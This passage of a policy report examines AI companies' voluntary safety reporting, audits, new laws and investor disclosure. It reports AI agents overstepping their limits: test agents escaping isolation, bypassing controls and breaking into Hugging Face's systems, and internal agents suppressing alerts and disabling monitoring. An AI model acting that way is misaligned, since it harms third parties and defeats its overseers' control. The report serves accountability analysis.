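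Companies also commonly report to prepare for regulation. NEC joined partly because it expected the Hiroshima process to align with future Japanese policy and wanted industry's views included from the start. Japan's 2025 AI law asks companies to be transparent. A Hiroshima report doesn't count as compliance, but it can help a company work out what it might have to disclose. Microsoft told the OECD that the framework could streamline reporting and align organisations as expectations develop. A global company would save a lot of work if one report satisfied several governments.

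Business at OECD, a business lobby group, took a similar position. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), published on 14 April, a day before OpenAI's and Anthropic's submissions, welcomes a common format that could make companies' risk measures easier to compare. It also stresses that companies share information "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations". These aims conflict, because readers can't compare two companies on a measure that one of them has chosen to leave out.

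### The objection to ranking

Ema and colleagues in Tokyo came to share the participants' objection to ranking and cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. If long answers or certain keywords earned higher rankings, companies could improve their scores without changing their safeguards. They would instead treat a report as a "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits to other schemes.

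But accepting this objection to comparisons would remove the incentive that drives disclosure in the economic models. The firm at 100 discloses its quality because readers will then value it above the firm at 80. If readers give both the same credit for taking part, neither gains by disclosing. Even companies with the strongest safeguards, which one would expect to welcome comparison, may object because they expect a crude ranking to miss what they do well. That fear is reasonable when most claims can't be checked.

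### Reasons for withholding

Companies mainly justify withholding information by citing trade secrets and security. *Reporting Business Risks* (2011), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, explains why a company's view of its own risks can be commercially valuable. If a firm that is good at judging risk reveals that a project is dangerous, it saves its rivals from an expensive mistake. An AI developer that explains which safeguard works best gives its rivals a similar benefit. But NTT describes AI risk management as an area for cooperation rather than competition, and companies in the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats. Trade secrecy, like security, is therefore a better reason to withhold a filter's design than its overall results.

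ICAEW considers legal exposure a serious deterrent to disclosure, although none of the eight companies that presented in Tokyo cited fear of lawsuits. Managers may be sued if a forecast proves misleading, and may lose their jobs if a problem occurs that they hadn't listed. Careful managers therefore choose wording that raises no expectations and covers every outcome. An AI company might also worry that an injured user's lawyer would quote its published miss rate as proof that it knew about the danger.

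Reporting also takes staff time. The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes about three to four hours to complete, which can hardly include the work of collecting and approving the answers. At Fujitsu, one coordinator had to bring together research, ethics, quality and security departments as well as overseas offices, whose priorities differed. Japanese companies also have to report in English, which a government adviser at the Tokyo event called a considerable burden. All this work could keep a small firm from reporting at all, but it is a poor explanation for why a company with thousands of employees would leave out a figure from a test it has already done.

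None of these reasons explains why companies left out facts they had already published, such as the power of OpenAI's board committee to delay a release and the rise in Google's emissions. Google may have preferred not to draw attention to an unflattering figure, but OpenAI had nothing to gain from leaving out the committee's power. The most likely explanation for OpenAI's omission is that nobody expected readers to look for that information.

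### Does reporting change conduct?

Participants often say that preparing a report helped them internally. According to the OECD, several found that it clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites such feedback as a sign that the framework is useful for more than transparency.

Companies gave more detail in Tokyo and in the handbook:

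| Company | Reported internal benefit |
|---|---|
| ABEJA | The person who had handled AI governance alone since joining in 2020 noticed "aspects he had previously overlooked" |
| Rakuten | Staff found that they could adapt many existing IT controls to AI |
| NTT | International work, including with the G7 and OECD, built momentum for its own governance programme |
| Microsoft | Teams created processes they can reuse for later transparency reports |
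| SoftBank | The company improved its AI ethics training and refined its operating rules for generative AI |

All of these accounts come from participants. At the Tokyo event, Tokyo College and its partners asked three of the companies to give one-minute presentations on the benefits of taking part, so a company with no benefits to report would have been unlikely to speak. Ema, who helped organise the event, had also invited ABEJA to join the framework.

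Most of the benefits also concern coordination rather than safeguards. SoftBank comes closest to reporting a change in conduct, but it doesn't say which rules it refined or what happened as a result. ABEJA doesn't name the aspects it had overlooked. A company would provide better evidence if it named a safeguard it added because it couldn't answer a question, and said when the safeguard took effect. Researchers could also compare companies that reported with similar ones that didn't, though companies already improving their governance may be more likely to volunteer.

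The benefit probably depends on how a company writes its report. A firm whose departments have never discussed AI together may learn a lot from the meetings. Microsoft could draw on several existing policies, so the questionnaire was less likely to reveal a gap. KDDI used AI to draft answers from public sources, which reduced its coordinator's work but may also have reduced the discussion between departments that other companies found most useful.

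ICAEW discusses the common argument that managers pay more attention to risks they have to report, but in 2011 it knew of no research showing whether external risk reporting had improved risk management.

### Boilerplate in corporate risk reports

Ordinary companies have reported business risks to investors for decades, often because the law requires it. Much of what they write is boilerplate that would fit almost any firm in the industry. ICAEW cites an Italian study of annual reports for 2001, which found "formal disclosure but substantial non-disclosure". In Britain, the Accounting Standards Board reviewed listed companies' reports from 2008 and 2009 and found that most complied technically but missed the spirit of the rules.

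The oil company BP listed 25 risk factors in its 2009 annual report, including a loss of containment of oil and gas that could kill people and damage the environment. The report appeared shortly before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. ICAEW considers BP's description reasonable, since nobody could have sensibly estimated the loss in advance. But investors couldn't have learned from that description whether BP's rigs were more dangerous than other companies'.

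Companies keep using boilerplate partly because it is safe. Managers list everything because readers may think they are unaware of any obvious risk they leave out. Managers who describe a specific danger that never materialises may appear to have been wrong, even if they prevented it. US regulators have told companies to be less generic, but ICAEW expects that this pressure may only produce longer generic text.

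Still, some risk reporting is informative, especially when it includes numbers. ICAEW cites a 2002 study by Jorion, which found that banks' "value at risk" figures helped predict how much their trading revenue would vary. These figures estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading under normal conditions. Studies of written risk sections have also found links with share prices, though ICAEW warns that these correlations may have other explanations.

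The comparison with AI reports is imperfect. Investors have a direct reason to study a company's risks, and regulators can challenge a poor report. A Hiroshima submission has fewer readers and no comparable regulator. Boilerplate in annual reports tends to list dangers, because warning investors of many risks protects the company against later complaints, while in Hiroshima submissions it tends to list good practices, because describing many safeguards makes an AI company look responsible.

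AI companies also have less excuse for general answers. Much corporate risk reporting concerns future events whose cost nobody can calculate, such as an oil spill, but many of the OECD's questions concern current practice, which a company can describe exactly. It can name the person who approves a release and count how many of 10,000 harmful test requests got past its filters.

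## Checking the reports: audits, legal duties and later events

Readers can't check most of a company's safety claims themselves, but they can rely on an independent party that has examined the evidence, or on a law that punishes false statements. They can also compare the company's reports with what later emerges from accidents, lawsuits and former employees.

### What outside checks cover

Evaluators such as METR test a particular version of a model, and their results show what that version could do under the test's conditions. How much they can learn depends on what the company provides, such as enough time, a version that doesn't refuse requests, or access to the model's reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it had access before release and could see the model's reasoning. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published text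 because it had received sensitive information. METR probably learned more under this arrangement than it would have otherwise, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything from the text.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. An auditor from a certification body reads the company's policies, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the policies. The auditor looks for evidence that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes, but doesn't test a model for dangerous capabilities or decide how much risk is acceptable. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year.

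The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in 2024 for four services, including Bedrock. Readers can learn little from such a certificate about how Amazon decides whether a new Nova model is too dangerous to release.

An audit of whether a company follows its own safety policy comes closer to testing its reports. Anthropic's policy provides for such an audit every year.

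| Company | Outside checks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yearly security audits; tests of some models by METR and Apollo; an investigation of a 2026 incident by METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate; yearly check of safety procedures under its policy; METR's review of a 2025 report on sabotage risk |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for cloud services; outside tests of Gemini models |
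| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Copilot products; outside security audits |
| Amazon | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for some cloud services; outside tests of Nova Premier |

None of these checks is an audit of a Hiroshima submission, which would require an auditor to ask for evidence for each answer. An auditor could easily check Anthropic's statement that all staff receive security training every year against training records. OpenAI's statement that it shares information about incidents "when appropriate" would be nearly impossible to audit, because the auditor would have no criterion to apply. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance of non-financial information, requires suitable criteria for this reason.

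An audit could also solve part of the confidentiality problem. An auditor could see a filter's exact miss rate and publicly confirm only that it was below 1%. But readers would have to trust an auditor whom the company had chosen and paid. Frontier AI has no system comparable to the one in financial reporting, where laws require listed companies to be audited and regulators inspect the auditors.

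### Duties that used to be voluntary

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US law to regulate frontier developers, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

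The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice explains how providers of the most powerful models can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still comply with the Act if they offer general-purpose models in the EU.

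| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 | In force; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Main target | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
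| Safety framework | Must be public | Must be public | Goes to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
| Report on each new model | Must be public | Must be public | Goes to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

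Under SB 53, a large developer must now publish much of what companies once volunteered in sections 1, 2 and 4 of the Hiroshima questionnaire. Its framework must explain how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and governs this process. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The EU code goes further than SB 53 because its signatories agree to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

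None of the three laws requires companies to publish what they spend on safety research or whether their charitable projects worked, so Hiroshima reporting is still one of the few places where companies answer such questions. The two state laws also focus on catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which wouldn't include a filter that often lets harassment through.

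### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the documents the law requires, so it should apply to a Hiroshima report on the same subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic made their first submissions before the law took effect, but their 2026 reports came afterward.

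The law exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is small for a company the size of OpenAI, but a case could also force it to hand over internal records.

New York's attorney general will also be able to seek penalties for false statements. The EU can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Because the AI Office receives the full documents, it can ask about passages that the public never sees.

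SB 53 also prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised for models with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed this, saying its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Commitments that can be read in two ways are much harder to enforce.

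The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain, the campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, compared the Frontier Governance Framework that the company wrote for these laws with its older Preparedness Framework. It calls the newer policy "watered-down" and lists several differences:

- The older framework commits OpenAI to stop further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has safeguards. The newer one omits this.
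- Under the older framework, OpenAI works with third parties on tests. Under the newer one, it "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one largely concerns models it releases.

The Preparedness Framework remains in effect, but OpenAI is harder to penalise for breaking a promise that appears only there. California would probably have to argue that the promise itself had misled people.

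### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could suspend or replace the state duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would probably suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

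Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Under the bill, federal officials could stop a release before it caused harm, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and penalties afterwards.

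Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. President Trump also signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California was still enforcing its laws against AI companies in November 2026.

### Disclosure to investors

Companies listed on a stock exchange already have to describe important risks to investors. Regulators and shareholders can sue them over misleading statements. In 2024, two US investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

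In *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a 2025 review for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell examined whether ordinary corporate reporting covers AI well. They read more than 200 formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others, such as banks, carmakers and retailers. They recorded which topics each company covered and in which type of report.

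| Topic | Share of companies covering it | In financial reports | In AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal non-compliance and liability | 84% | 82% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity breaches and system failures | 80% | 78% | 10% |
| Fairness and bias | 64% | 36% | 44% |
| Board involvement in AI | 58% | 48% | 12% |
| Effects on the workforce | 32% | 18% | 8% |
| Risks from customers' use of AI | 30% | 26% | 10% |

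Forty-one of the 50 companies warned investors about legal risks from technology, but none did so in a report on AI. Part of the difference arises because some companies publish no AI report, but it also fits companies' incentives. A company may be sued for leaving a legal risk out of a financial report, while in a voluntary AI report it would rather describe its principles.

The review doesn't suggest that investors get better evidence about safety. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that quantitative metrics were absent and that formal reports didn't disclose the risks of specific models. The percentages may overstate disclosure, because the team counted borderline cases as coverage and measured whether a topic appeared, not how well a company explained it. The team also kept the companies anonymous, so readers can't use the results to check a particular AI developer.

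In July 2026, Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) followed with a draft that companies can use alongside existing reporting standards. It contains some questions that would improve a Hiroshima report:

- What level of risk triggers the board's attention or public disclosure?
- Who carries out audits, how often, and what changes as a result?
- How many people, and how much money and time, does the company devote to managing AI risks?
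- Do executives lose pay when the company breaks its commitments?

The draft creates no legal duty and lets companies decide what is material, meaning important enough to affect readers' decisions. This helps keep reports short, but an investor and a member of the public may find different facts important. For example, cutting a safety budget from $20 million to $5 million could be too small a change to affect the share price of a company worth trillions, but it would matter to anyone concerned about its models. Partnership on AI also distinguishes between readers, listing safety researchers among the main users of system cards and incident reports but expecting them to get little from financial filings.

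OpenAI may soon have to disclose risks to investors too. Its chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to press coverage cited by Not For Private Gain. A prospectus for new shares would have to describe the main risks, and OpenAI could be liable for material errors or omissions. OpenAI could still describe those risks in the boilerplate common in other companies' filings.

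### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the California complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

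OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. In a longer report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls and compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It said the incident hadn't affected customer data or how its products worked. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

Critics accept much of this account but argue that OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. In its September report, Not For Private Gain sets out the sequence, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

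1. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents which were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages. They didn't understand how important this was.
2. On 27 June, staff who were investigating suspicious activity linked it to the cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
3. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the problem and resumed the tests three days later.
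4. The agents found another way out and attacked Hugging Face.
5. OpenAI didn't realise for about a week that its models were responsible, and only did so after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's restructuring and wants closer oversight of the company, so its judgment that the attack was avoidable isn't neutral. The dates are more useful because readers can check them against OpenAI's technical report.

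OpenAI's April 2025 Hiroshima submission contained relevant information but would have reassured readers too much. OpenAI wrote that it restricted access to secure test environments, monitored them and logged activity in them, and that it monitored advanced agents in real time. A reader would reasonably have expected monitoring during a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI acknowledged after the incident that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

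The incident doesn't prove that the submission was false. OpenAI wrote it 15 months earlier, about older models, and didn't claim that every type of monitor covered every test. The company also reconstructed the agents' activity in detail, including more than 70,000 messages and files, which suggests that its statement about logging was accurate. But the incident shows why a company should report how much agent activity it monitors. Readers could have seen the gap if OpenAI had given a figure, such as "we monitor 60% of internal agent runs", instead of saying only that it monitors agents.

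OpenAI did more to keep its promise in the Preparedness Framework to stop developing a Critical model until it has safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra models might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that it had paused a significant number of training and testing workloads until they met stricter security requirements. The threshold evidently affected what the company did. But OpenAI hadn't yet written down which safeguards a Critical model needed, so nobody outside the company could judge whether the ones it chose were sufficient. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI hadn't updated the framework since April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI announced in August that it would do so.

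Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board committee that can delay a release, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had formally requested delays twice. He said that on other occasions its questions had delayed a model without a formal request. His sworn testimony supports OpenAI's claim that the committee has real power. It doesn't show whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed this either.

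Anthropic and Meta models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, although Not For Private Gain attributes those incidents to configuration errors by an outside vendor and considers OpenAI's more serious. The 2025 Hiroshima answers had given little information about how companies contain the models they test.

SB 53 might not require a developer to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack, because it is debatable whether the attack meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even when a company reports an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, the public will see only anonymous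 summaries, starting in 2027.

### The dismissed researchers and the evaluator

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research published their findings in August, on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI and its safety staff then had a dispute over contact with METR.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's summary of the coverage, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

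The fired researchers disputed OpenAI's account in a letter to its safety oversight bodies. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that Korbak was told only that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

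Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. A company has to protect model weights and unfixed security flaws even from people with good intentions. It could also use a broad confidentiality rule to punish employees who tell an evaluator something embarrassing. OpenAI could help readers judge by publishing the rule and describing the type of information involved, without revealing the information itself.

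OpenAI had disclosed in its reports that METR tested some of its models and that employees could report suspected breaches through a Raising Concerns Policy. In its Hiroshima submission, the company didn't explain what staff may tell an evaluator or who settles a disagreement about access. Those rules affect how much weight an outside evaluation deserves, because an evaluator who sees only approved files could miss a failed test that they might have learned about by speaking freely with researchers.

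The dismissals therefore raise doubts about future evaluations more than past ones. The researchers fear that OpenAI's handling of the case has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, evaluators will hear about fewer problems, and readers won't be able to tell from the published reports. The dismissals don't show that METR's August findings were wrong or that OpenAI hid anything from METR.

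SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act on it. The law doesn't list outside evaluators, so an employee who reports a danger to one, such as METR, may not have the same protection.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

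Robinson's criticism deserves attention because he knew how OpenAI prepared its reports. But "broken" is a judgment about the company's culture and doesn't identify an error in a system card or any other document. OpenAI's Hiroshima answers on governance do little to confirm or contradict him because they describe committees and training but not how often management overrules safety staff. A former report writer could provide much stronger evidence by identifying a statement that managers changed and the facts they left out, though a confidentiality agreement might prevent that.

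### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI and its nonprofit parent.

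According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents. Its April 2025 submission said only that it wrote about incidents "occasionally" and shared information "when appropriate", so readers could not estimate how many it left out.

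The other incidents may have been minor, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have. OpenAI may also have used a broader definition of an incident with investigators than in its public reports. Bonta says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

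OpenAI says it has been open about the problem, pointing to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and a new framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which agents act against its instructions. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

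The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices in general, so Bonta can use it against misleading safety claims, including those that no law required a company to make and those unrelated to catastrophic risk. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but he also wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

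The case could also discourage candour, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own report from early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other developers might conclude that publishing such a finding is dangerous. To avoid that effect, a court could lower the penalty if the company disclosed the problem promptly and raise it if the company concealed it.

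The allegations are unproven. If the case goes ahead, Bonta can demand internal records and question employees under oath, which would give him far better access than any evaluator or certification body has had. A court could then compare OpenAI's public promises with what its staff knew at the time, including which of the 80 incidents they considered serious.
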